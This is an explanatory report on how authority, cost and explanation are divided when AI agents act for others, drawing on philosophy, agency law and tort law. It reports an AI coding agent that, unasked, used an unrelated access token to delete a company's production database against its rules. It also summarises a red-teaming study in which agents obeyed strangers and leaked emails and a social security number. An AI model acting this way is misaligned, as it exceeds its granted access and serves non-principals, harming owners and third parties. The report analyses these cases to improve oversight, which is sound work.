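# Authority, cost and explanation when AI agents act for others

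## What can come apart when an AI agent acts for someone?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or accounts, such as sending money or deleting files. A chatbot only produces text, and a person then decides what to do with it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from the summer of 2025, in which 62 per cent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

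When an AI agent does damage, several parties can be responsible in different ways. One may have had the power to stop the agent, another may lose money, and a third may hold the only record of what happened. One way to distinguish these is to split responsibility into authority, exposure and explanation. The split draws on older ideas from law, moral philosophy and the study of public administration, though no single text seems to have introduced it. It is a working tool rather than an established theory.

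### Agents, delegation and the parties

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. Staufer and colleagues, whose index documents 30 widely used products, set four tests instead of choosing one. A system had to work with little oversight and make consequential decisions without constant input from its user. It had to pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls on its own. It needed write access to a computer and a choice of tools, so that it could change something outside the conversation. It also had to cope with vague instructions across a range of related tasks. A program that only handles refunds for a shop would fail the last test, and the index leaves out such single-purpose products. This report uses a broader definition that includes them, because they can still pay out a great deal of money.

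Staufer and colleagues point out that chatbots often do harm when somebody acts on their output, for instance by running malicious code that a model wrote, whereas an agent can do the harm directly. With a chatbot, there is usually a person between the text and the effect who is an obvious candidate for all three elements, but an agent can remove that person.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of "task execution authority" to a system that works on the user's behalf. The principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent, human or software, acts. Economists have long studied what can go wrong when human agents have their own aims and may withhold information from their principals or serve themselves. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind write that most present AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda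 of this kind, but that a badly specified objective can still cause a system to do something other than what its principal wanted.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) describes AI agents as proxies inside the user's own account, where they can read messages, fill in forms and coordinate a series of steps. It calls their authority "derivative" because it comes from what the user could have done by hand. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), a person who takes over a function traditionally takes over responsibility for it along with the power, while delegation to a program is a one-sided act that the human determines entirely. A shop can ask its refund clerk why she paid a refund, and it can dismiss her. Software that replaces her does not accept responsibility and has no job to lose, so whatever responsibility she carried must fall to someone else.

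Suppose an online shoe shop lets an AI agent issue refunds of up to 200 euros without asking anyone. One Friday evening, a fault in the parcel-tracking feed starts marking orders as returned when the customers still have the shoes. By Monday morning, the agent has issued 250 refunds averaging 160 euros, for a total of 40,000 euros.

The developer is whoever builds the model or the product, which here includes both an AI company and the software supplier that turned the company's model into a refund service. The shop is the deployer because it puts the agent to work. The user makes the immediate request, in this case a customer asking for her money back. Affected parties are those who feel the result, including the shop's owner and any customers with genuine returns whose refunds stall because the account is empty. These roles can overlap, as when someone whose personal agent books her flights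 is both deployer and user. The principal is the party the agent acts for, which may not be the user. The refund agent takes its requests from customers, but it acts for the shop, so the shop is the principal.

### Three elements and three questions

Authority is the power to permit, limit and stop an action, so we can find who held it by asking who could have stopped the action. An agent's permission to pay is different, because someone with authority grants it and can withdraw it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable digital identities, separates the two. Ownership ties an agent to the human responsible for it. Delegation gives the agent a right to act for a set period, which can be revoked early if the agent misbehaves.

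"Could have" is meant strictly here, so a manager who may suspend the refund agent only during office hours has no authority over what it does on Saturday night. Timing matters most when an action is hard to undo. Tomašev and colleagues list financial trades, database deletions and emails to outsiders among the irreversible tasks, and they want stricter safeguards for these than for a draft that someone can discard. A refund falls in between, since the shop can ask for the money back and some customers will return it.

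Exposure, also called cost here, means standing to lose money, liberty, position or reputation if the agent's action goes wrong. It exists before anything has happened, so a person who stands to lose has a reason to check the agent's settings before it acts. Exposure can also fall on people who never agreed to the arrangement and do not know that an agent is involved.

Explanation concerns who can give a true account of what the agent did and why, and who has a duty to give it. Being able to give that account depends largely on the trace, the stored record of the agent's inputs, steps, tool calls and outputs. Whether anyone has a duty to give it depends on somebody being entitled to ask for it.

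### The refund weekend, with one element removed at a time

In the first case, the manager owns the shop. She set the 200-euro limit and can suspend the agent from her phone. The 40,000 euros come out of her own profits. She has the full trace, and the bank that finances her stock requires a written report on any large loss. Authority, cost and explanation all rest with her, but the error still happened because her phone was switched off all weekend. On Monday, she suspends the agent, reads in the trace that every refund followed a false "returned" signal, reports this to the bank and sets a daily cap of 1,000 euros. She can correct the problem because she knows what went wrong and can change the settings, and she has a reason to do so because she would pay for another loss.

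In another version of this case, the manager has no authority over the agent, and only the software supplier's staff can change the limit or suspend it. She notices the refunds at noon on Saturday and spends the rest of the weekend writing to a support address. She still bears the loss and has to report to the bank, and she can describe the refunds accurately, but she couldn't stop them. Authority here is misplaced, meaning that the party who holds it lacks the other two elements. The supplier could have stopped the payments, but it loses nothing by them and doesn't have to explain them to anyone. If the supplier had built no way to suspend the agent, the power to stop it would have been missing, meaning that nobody held it. Somebody has to create a missing element, for example by building a switch, whereas a contract can fix a misplaced one by moving it to the manager or making the supplier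 share the loss.

In the next case, the manager can stop the agent again, has the trace and writes the report, but she is an employee with a fixed salary and a secure job. The 40,000 euro loss falls on the shop's owner, who lives abroad and has never seen the refund screen, so exposure is misplaced. It is hard for financial exposure to be missing altogether, because somebody bears the loss when money leaves an account. If the shop recovers the money, the loss falls on customers who may have spent it in good faith, and if an insurer pays, the cost is spread across its policyholders. Other forms of exposure can be missing completely, and in many organisations nobody's job, licence or reputation depends on how the refund agent behaves.

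Explanation can fail in more ways because it has two parts, the duty to account for what the agent did and the ability to do so. Suppose the manager again owns the shop and holds the switch, but the agent stored no trace. She owes the bank a report and can write only that the money went out. If a complete trace exists on the supplier's servers but the supplier treats it as a trade secret, she still owes the report, but only the supplier can explain what happened, and it has no duty to. In both cases explanation in the full sense is missing, because no one has both the duty and the ability. If the contract obliged the supplier to deliver a report within ten days, explanation would be misplaced instead, because the supplier would have to account for the weekend, and could, but it could not have stopped what happened and would not bear the loss.

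The agent itself has none of the elements in any of these versions. It had a task and a permission, but it has no money of its own and no duty to anyone, even if it can give a fluent reason for each of the 250 refunds.

### The accounts behind the split

Philosophers and lawyers distinguished several meanings of "responsible" long before there were AI agents. In the postscript to *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart identified four. The chapter *Hart on Responsibility* recounts that he started from a story about a drunken sea captain, but the four senses also apply to the shoe shop. The manager is responsible for refunds because her job includes that duty (role-responsibility). The faulty parcel feed is responsible for the false refunds because it caused them, and a cause need not be a person (causal responsibility). The law may hold the shop responsible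 and make it pay (liability-responsibility). And the manager is a responsible adult because she has the understanding, reasoning and self-control that make it sensible to hold her responsible for anything (capacity-responsibility).

Liability is the legal part of exposure. Explanation requires capacity, since someone who cannot reason cannot account for her actions. Role-responsibility is closest to authority, but a duty to look after refunds differs from the power to stop them. The manager who wrote to the support address all weekend had the duty but not the power. Causal responsibility matches none of the three elements.

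Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, rebuilt Hart's scheme around the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be an AI-based system, an individual human or an institution. The occurrence may be an output of the system, something that people or institutions decided, did or left undone, or a consequence such as a collision. They keep the causal, role and liability senses, take capacity for granted in people, and add moral responsibility. Each sense then gets its own criteria or conditions:

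- An actor is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the event. One event therefore has many causes, and the missing daily cap counts as well as the parcel feed.
- A role-responsibility should be clear, suited to its context, achievable in practice and free of conflict with the actor's other duties. Expecting a human to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly fails the third of these.
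- Liability in negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that lies within the scope of the duty. Vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for an employee's wrong without being at fault itself, is a separate route to the same court.
- An event is morally attributable to someone who caused it, could in practice have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result. It is then reasonable to ask that person for reasons. Blame requires, in addition, that the person fell short of a moral duty or standard.

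On this scheme, an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot owe duties, bear liability or deserve blame. Porter and colleagues regard talk of transferring moral responsibility to it as illegitimate, and sometimes as a way for people to escape their own. This is in tension with Tomašev and colleagues' definition of intelligent delegation, which includes a transfer of responsibility and accountability and allows an AI to be either the delegator or the delegate. If Porter and colleagues are right, some person or company behind an AI delegate has to be accountable for what it does.

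They also warn that sanctions tend to fall on the human nearest to the machine, who is often the easiest to sue and blame. The literature calls a person in this position a "liability sink" or a "moral crumple zone". Their example is the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but only she was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company.

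A different worry is that nobody will be responsible for what a machine does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine has control because she can learn from the manual what it will do. She is responsible while it behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. Responsibility is harder to assign when machines learn, because they change their own rules while in use. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had altered its own parameters since installation and that no one could have predicted this behaviour. Matthias calls it a responsibility gap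 when nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to assume responsibility for them. He did not think society could realistically do without such machines.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that Matthias described only one of several gaps. He described the culpability gap, in which something goes wrong and many people contributed, but each has a legitimate excuse. They add three more. In a moral accountability gap, people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another, as when a doctor relies on a diagnostic system whose reasoning neither she nor its designers can reconstruct. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because programmers at a private contractor now exercise the real discretion. An active responsibility gap arises before any harm, when engineers,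 managers or users do not see that preventing harm is their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it.

Large bureaucracies produced these gaps before learning machines did, through what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no individual seems answerable for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an opposing view, attributed to Simpson and Müller (2016), that some missing culpability is tolerable. Bridges occasionally collapse with nobody to blame, and society accepts this if the builders took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody yet knows what reasonable precautions are for AI, so the comparison assumes what is in dispute.

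Both kinds of accountability gap concern explanation. For the public kind, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci borrow a definition from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) needed a concept narrow enough to check whether the European Union suffers from accountability deficits. He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a journalist or, in the shoe shop example, the bank, and it need not be the actor's principal.

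The last clause of the definition was controversial, and some scholars thought that reporting and debate were enough. Bovens sided with those who include consequences. He argued that an actor who explains itself without facing possible consequences is merely volunteering information, though nobody has to impose them for the actor to be held to account. He also distinguished transparency from accountability, since publishing documents does not guarantee that any particular body will scrutinise them. A supplier that posted the refund agent's whole trace online would be transparent but still would not have to answer to anyone.

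Koppell (2005) divided accountability into transparency, liability, controllability, responsibility and responsiveness. The first three resemble explanation, exposure and authority, respectively, so his scheme is closer to the three-way split than Bovens's own. Bovens mentions Koppell's scheme but objects that such broad definitions of accountability are hard to test, because each part needs its own measure and the parts do not lie on one scale.

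Applying his definition to software raises the question of who the actor is. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) treats the AI system as a "proxy actor" whose written reasons auditors can examine as though they were an account. The paper calls this a methodological abstraction and does not claim the system is a legal person or a moral agent.

Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, also uses three terms, but his subject is what makes a person a fitting target for moral reactions. Talbert (2016) explains the terms in a review of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*. Attributability concerns a person's character and invites admiration or disdain. Answerability concerns her judgement and applies when we can sensibly ask her why she did one thing instead of another. Accountability concerns her regard for others and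 makes anger or gratitude appropriate. A person can be responsible in one of these senses but not another. A psychopath, for example, may deserve disdain for his cruelty, which belongs to his character, but not be a proper target for anger, because he cannot take up the point of view of the person he hurt.

Smith (2012) disputes that these are three separate kinds of responsibility. Replying to Shoemaker, she argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Their disagreement depends largely on cases such as a mother who goes on caring for her son, a serial killer, though she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thinks her care reveals who she is but doesn't rest on reasons she could defend. Smith thinks it does rest on reasons, found in the history she shares with her son, and notes that a mother who had given the boy up at birth would probably not feel it. For Smith, what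 Shoemaker calls accountability is answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to others.

The table sets each account beside the three elements.

| Account | Authority | Exposure | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart | In part: a role brings duties, though not always the power to stop | Liability-responsibility | Only its precondition, capacity |
| Bovens | Only where the forum is also the principal or has a veto | Consequences that the actor may face | The duty to explain and justify conduct to a forum |
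| Shoemaker | Not covered | Disdain, disapproval and anger | Answerability |
| Matthias | Control, as a condition of responsibility | Blame and liability, which lapse without control | One of two meanings he gives to being responsible |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | In part: active responsibility is a duty to prevent harm | Culpability | Moral and public accountability |
| Porter and colleagues | In part: roles, and the condition that the actor could have chosen otherwise | Legal liability and moral blame | Moral attributability, which makes it fair to ask for reasons |

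The entries under authority differ the most. For Matthias, control includes being able to predict what the machine will do. By that standard, even the manager with the switch on her phone lacked control, because she could not have known on Friday that the parcel feed would fail. If authority instead means being able to stop the payments, she had it all weekend.

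## What was the agent allowed to do?

The shoe shop's software agent had permission to refund returned orders up to 200 euros, but nobody at the shop wanted it to pay customers who still had their shoes. Whether it was allowed to make those 250 payments depends on whether we go by its permission or the shop's wishes. Courts have faced similar questions about human agents for centuries. The rules they developed, called agency law, determine when one person's acts bind another.

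### How agency law grants authority

In agency law, "authority" means an agent's power to change the principal's legal position, such as by making a contract that binds her. It is closer to a permission than to the power to stop an action. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that judges often follow, distinguishes actual from apparent authority.

An agent has actual authority when she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to take the action. This authority is express if the principal put it into words, as when the shop's owner tells a refund clerk she may pay back up to 200 euros. It is implied if it covers steps the job requires but nobody spelled out. The same clerk may pay a courier six euros to collect a returned parcel, even though the owner never mentioned couriers.

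Apparent authority protects outsiders. It exists when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. Suppose the owner privately cuts the clerk's limit to 50 euros but leaves her at the returns desk under a sign offering refunds of up to 200. If she promises a customer 150 euros, the shop has to pay, even though she broke her orders. A stranger who bought a copy of the shop's uniform and made the same promise could not bind the shop, because the shop had done nothing to mislead the customer.

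A principal can also approve an act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the clerk orders 300 euros' worth of boxes without authority, and the owner reads the invoice and uses the boxes anyway, the order binds the owner as if he had authorised it from the start. The owner must generally know the important facts, or knowingly take the risk of not finding out. That condition matters for software that takes thousands of actions a day, because its principal will never hear of most of them.

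The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent. These rules therefore apply to AI agents only by analogy, or through the people who use them.

### Instructions, access and intent

When people say an AI agent had "authority" to do something, they may mean any of three layers. Instructions are what people told the agent, either in standing rules or in a particular request. Access is what the agent's credentials let it do. Credentials are passwords, keys or tokens that a computer system accepts as proof of permission. Intent is what the principal actually wanted.

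These layers usually stay aligned in a human employee because she understands her job. A cleaner may have a key to the cash office, but she knows she isn't allowed to empty the safe. The legal test for actual authority depends on what she could reasonably believe her employer wanted, and having the key makes little difference. A server checks the key but has no information about what the employer wanted.

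The refund agent followed its instructions and stayed within its access but defeated the shop's intent. In April 2026, an agent at a small American software company went against both instructions and intent while staying within its access.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one those firms depended on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the service, when it came across a credential that did not match.

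The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access token in a file unrelated to the task and used the token to send Railway one delete command. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

According to Crane, both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules told the agent to avoid destructive acts. The rule that appears in his post forbids destructive or irreversible "git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Git manages versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent violated the rule's obvious purpose but not its wording. A human contractor would have had trouble defending herself with that distinction, because she could not reasonably have believed that PocketOS wanted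 its database deleted.

Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so the backups seemed to be gone too, and PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes a 30-hour outage. Crane himself says only that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his service was running again on the old copy, with large gaps.

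On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data had been recovered, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the restoration as apparently complete. Giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the delete command had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies off site in case of disaster.

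Several people had set the permissions and limits that mattered that afternoon:

| Permission or limit | Who set it | Effect on the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against destructive acts | Cursor and PocketOS | Told the agent not to do it, but could not block it |
| The token on the developer's machine | Crane, who made it for managing web domains | Gave the agent a way into Railway |
| The token's reach | Railway designed the options, and PocketOS ended up with the broadest | Covered every project in the account |
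| Immediate deletion through the programming interface | Railway | Left no time to undo the command |

Crane and Railway disagree about the third row. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so a token for web domains could also destroy data. He says nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones tied to a single project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Crane seems to be wrong about environments but may still be right about operations. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists are restricted by where they work, and he mentions none that could change domains but not delete volumes.

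It was publicly known that Railway deleted a volume immediately when a program sent the command through its API, whereas anyone who used the dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind. Another customer lost a volume through the API on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and quoted documentation that described the deletion as permanent.

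Railway confirms what passed through its own systems: the token was valid and had account-wide reach, and a production volume was deleted immediately. The nature of the task, the credential mismatch, the purpose of the token, the wording of the rules and the trouble at the rental desks come from Crane's account. Abdelwahab also writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but a hosting company would not normally see what its customer typed into Cursor. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery. The agent's written "confession" is weak evidence of why it acted.

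The deletion went through because the agent's token allowed it, even though it went against both the instructions and the principal's intent. Railway's server could not take either into account, so it handled the request as it would have handled one from an ordinary deployment script. If the token had only allowed domain changes, the agent would have received an error message instead. Crane could also have reversed the deletion that afternoon if Railway had delayed it by 48 hours.

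Instructions are still useful. A model follows them most of the time, and if it had done so here, the breadth of the token would never have come to light. But a limit on access works even when the model doesn't comply, and Railway's fix was a limit of this kind. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface now wait 48 hours as well, so that an "overeager agent" cannot destroy data with a single command.

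The token functioned partly like apparent authority in law. PocketOS had created it, and Railway acted on it without checking the authority behind it. The comparison is imperfect because Railway designed the tokens and knew what access they gave, whereas a customer at a returns desk did not design the sign above the desk.

### When the user agrees and the platform does not

PocketOS owned the data that its agent destroyed. Many agents work on systems that belong to someone else, where the principal's permission may not be enough. *Delegation Rights* described an agent's authority as coming from what its user could do by hand. That leaves open whether a user who is allowed to shop on a website may also send software to shop there for her.

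Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity concerns this question. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can enter a user's password-protected Amazon account and buy things when she tells it to. Before Comet launched, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's analysis, *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the assistant's web traffic so that Amazon could recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart.

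On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought it didn't matter that users had let the assistant into their accounts, because Amazon had not given it permission.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026) explains its reasoning in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The hacking law punishes a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. The assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it cannot be what the law treats as accessing Amazon. On the facts before the court, Perplexity did not access Amazon either, because the users reached it through their own computers. The judges also worried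 that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals for using an agent.

The court held that Perplexity was probably the wrong party to accuse under this particular law. It did not hold that a user's consent overrides a platform's refusal, and it expressly left other claims open, including claims for civil wrongs. It added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments appear below McCarthy's analysis, points out that the ruling may leave users exposed, since they are now the ones who "access" the site. He also expects courts to look more closely at what the software provider does behind the scenes, because a sufficiently involved provider could become the legally relevant actor.

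On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Perplexity out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the August ruling stands. The lawsuit continues in the district court, where Amazon has filed an amended complaint. In it, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

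Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon also began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, on 20 September. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complains that Muse, too, does not identify itself while browsing. The right to refuse agents is of little use to a platform that cannot tell them from customers, so both disputes are partly about whether agents must identify themselves.

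### When a stranger gives the orders

Apparent authority deals with outsiders who misjudge an agent, but an AI agent can also misjudge outsiders and obey someone who has no right to instruct it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied this by running six agents for two weeks in a laboratory with real email accounts, a chat server, stored memory and control of their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner, who had configured it and could change its permissions. Twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

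The agents carried out most requests from people who did not own them, as long as the requests did not look openly harmful. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another refused to give out a social security number but disclosed it when asked for the whole email that contained it. But one agent refused to forge the sender of an email however the researcher reframed the task, and another refused to alter stored messages even though it was technically able to.

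Shapira and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of whom the agent serves, who else is involved and what it owes to each. The agents' configuration files named their owners, but a language model receives its instructions and other people's messages as one stream of text, with no dependable way to check who wrote what. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or insistent. The study was designed to find failures, not to estimate how often a deployed agent would obey a stranger. It does show that naming an owner in an agent's instructions is not enough to put that owner in control, because a stranger whom the agent obeys can use all the access the owner granted.

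### Approving what one cannot check

A common remedy is to have a person approve the agent's actions before they take effect. How much control this gives her depends on whether she has real authority or only formal authority, a distinction the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision and tends to go to whoever has the information.

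In their model, a principal and a subordinate choose among projects, some so bad that picking a project blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Both study the projects. The principal learns what they are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. The principal's preferred project is worth *B* to her, and the subordinate's preferred project is worth α*B* to the principal, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree.

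Suppose the principal has formal authority. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal, because α*B* is better than nothing. Before the cost of her own study, she can therefore expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, even though the right to decide never leaves the principal.

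If the principal is a reviewer and the subordinate is an AI agent, *e* is close to 1 because the agent always has a proposal ready. If it sends her 200 actions a day and she has time to understand 20 of them, *E* is 0.1. She has formal authority over all 200, but the agent has real authority over the 180 she doesn't understand. If α is 0.9, she can expect 0.91*B* per action. Understanding one more action would gain her only 0.1*B* on average, and that gain shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable, which gives her less reason to check it.

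Her behaviour is rational in the model only because the model assumes that the subordinate's proposals are, on average, better than doing nothing. An average is a poor guide to supervision when a few actions can do most of the damage. Deleting a production database, for example, is far worse than doing nothing. If 179 unchecked approvals each save the company five euros and the 180th costs it 40,000, the company ends the day 39,105 euros worse off.

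Aghion and Tirole also argued that a principal may gain from being too busy to interfere, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. This argument does not apply well to software, which does not lose motivation when a reviewer rejects its work. Its owner can supervise it more closely, and the only drawback is the extra time the reviewer spends.

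After the PocketOS deletion, Crane demanded that destructive commands require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. That would have given him formal authority over the deletion, but his real authority would have depended on the information in the message. The agent assumed the volume was a staging one, and a tired developer who saw only an identification number might have assumed the same and pressed "yes".

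### Making authority provable

A confirmation message also doesn't help a shop or bank that receives an order from an agent and wants to know whether a real customer authorized it. Several groups want agents to carry proof of this. In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents. It relies on mandates, which are digital records that the user signs cryptographically so that others can verify who signed them and detect any later change. If the user is present, she signs a mandate for the exact basket and price. For purchases made while she is away, she signs one in advance that states what the agent may buy and under what conditions, for example two concert tickets for no more than 150 euros.

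Delegation credentials apply the same idea beyond payments. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposed extending the systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another. One token would identify the user, a second would identify the agent, and a third would record what the user had allowed the agent to do. A website could then reject any request outside those permissions.

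Such credentials bring an agent's access closer to its instructions. A token that recorded "may change web domains" in a form that Railway's server enforced would have stopped the PocketOS agent. Credentials also help against impostors, because a stranger on a chat server cannot produce the owner's signature. They are less useful for ensuring that an agent does what its user intended. An agent that misreads a vague request, or is manipulated by a malicious web page, can still do something its user would hate within the limits she signed. A credential also doesn't oblige a platform to admit the agent.

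The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, would create that obligation. It would give users a "right of delegation" on large online platforms, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A user could appoint a "custodial user agent". DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, describes this, based on the June draft, as software that the user has expressly authorised to deal with a platform for her. The platform would have to admit the agent on the same terms as the user. In return, the agent's provider would register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and the agent would have to follow the user's instructions, avoid self-dealing and keep real-time records. The agent could not hand its authority to another agent without permission, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their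 Own AI Agents*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would select or develop standards for delegations that others can verify and users can revoke.

The bill would not directly settle the Perplexity dispute. It is written for agents that enter a platform through a separate interface, whereas Comet's assistant works inside the user's own browser. It also does not address when an agent's act legally binds its user, or who bears the loss when an agent with valid credentials exceeds what the user authorised. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. A signed delegation would prove that she asked for a good hotel, but not how much she was willing to pay.

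In July, the bill was pending before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, and Warner would then have to reintroduce it.

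## Why do employers pay for acts they forbade?

When a worker injures somebody or steals from them, courts apply vicarious liability instead of agency law, which makes the employer liable for the worker's wrong. Suppose the shoe shop employs a bicycle courier. The owner has told him in writing never to ride on the pavement, but he does, and he breaks a pedestrian's wrist. In England and most countries that inherited its common law, the shop has to compensate her, even though the owner was not careless and had forbidden exactly what the courier did.

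### What the injured person has to prove

The pedestrian must first show that the courier committed a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence, assault or fraud. If he was riding carefully and she stepped out in front of him, neither he nor the shop owes her anything. Vicarious liability rests on the courier's breach of his own duty and does not require the shop to have owed her one, as Lord Burrows explains in the leading English case, the UK Supreme Court's *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023). The law still treats the shop and the courier as joint wrongdoers, so she can claim the full amount from either of them.

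She must then show that the courier's relationship with the shop was one of employment or "akin to employment". Judges consider whether the organisation pays the worker, how far it controls him, how integral his work is to what it does, and how it appoints and dismisses people. In 2016, the Supreme Court accepted that a prisoner working in a prison kitchen was close enough to an employee for the prison service to be liable when he carelessly dropped a bag of rice on someone's back. The doctrine does not cover a true independent contractor, who runs his own business. In 2020, the court held that Barclays Bank was not liable for a doctor who allegedly assaulted job applicants during medical examinations that the bank had arranged. He charged a fee for each report, and the bank's work was a minor part of his practice.

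Finally, the wrong must be "so closely connected" with the worker's authorised acts that a court can "fairly and properly" regard him as having acted in the course of his employment. Lord Reed warned in 2020 that judges should not read these words as permission to follow their personal sense of justice. They are supposed to look for guidance in earlier decisions, so most of the test's meaning comes from those cases.

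### Disobedient drivers and a dishonest clerk

In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a cart knocked down a man crossing a street in the City of London and broke his leg. Morison, who owned the cart, argued that his servants had no business driving it there. Baron Parke told the jury that Morison would be liable if the driver had gone out of his way while on his master's business, even against his master's implied orders, but not if the driver was "on a frolic of his own". The jury found for the injured man. Lawyers still use "frolic" for a trip unrelated to the job and "detour" for one that only strays from it.

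The London General Omnibus Company gave its drivers cards telling them not to race or obstruct other companies' buses. One driver pulled across the road to block a rival bus and overturned it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the court still held the company liable, because the driver was doing its work, driving a bus and competing for passengers, in a way it had forbidden. Mr Justice Willes thought the law would be futile if a master could escape liability by giving his servant secret instructions. An employer could then pass the risks of its business to the public simply by forbidding harmful acts.

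A ban can still matter if it excludes a whole kind of work from the job. In *Plumb v Cobden Flour Mills* (1914), a case about compensation for an injured worker, Lord Dunedin distinguished prohibitions that limit what an employee is there to do from those that only govern how he does it. The courier who rides on the pavement is still doing his job, though badly. The shop would have a much better defence if the returns clerk, whose job involves no driving, borrowed its van for a weekend away, because she would not be doing her job.

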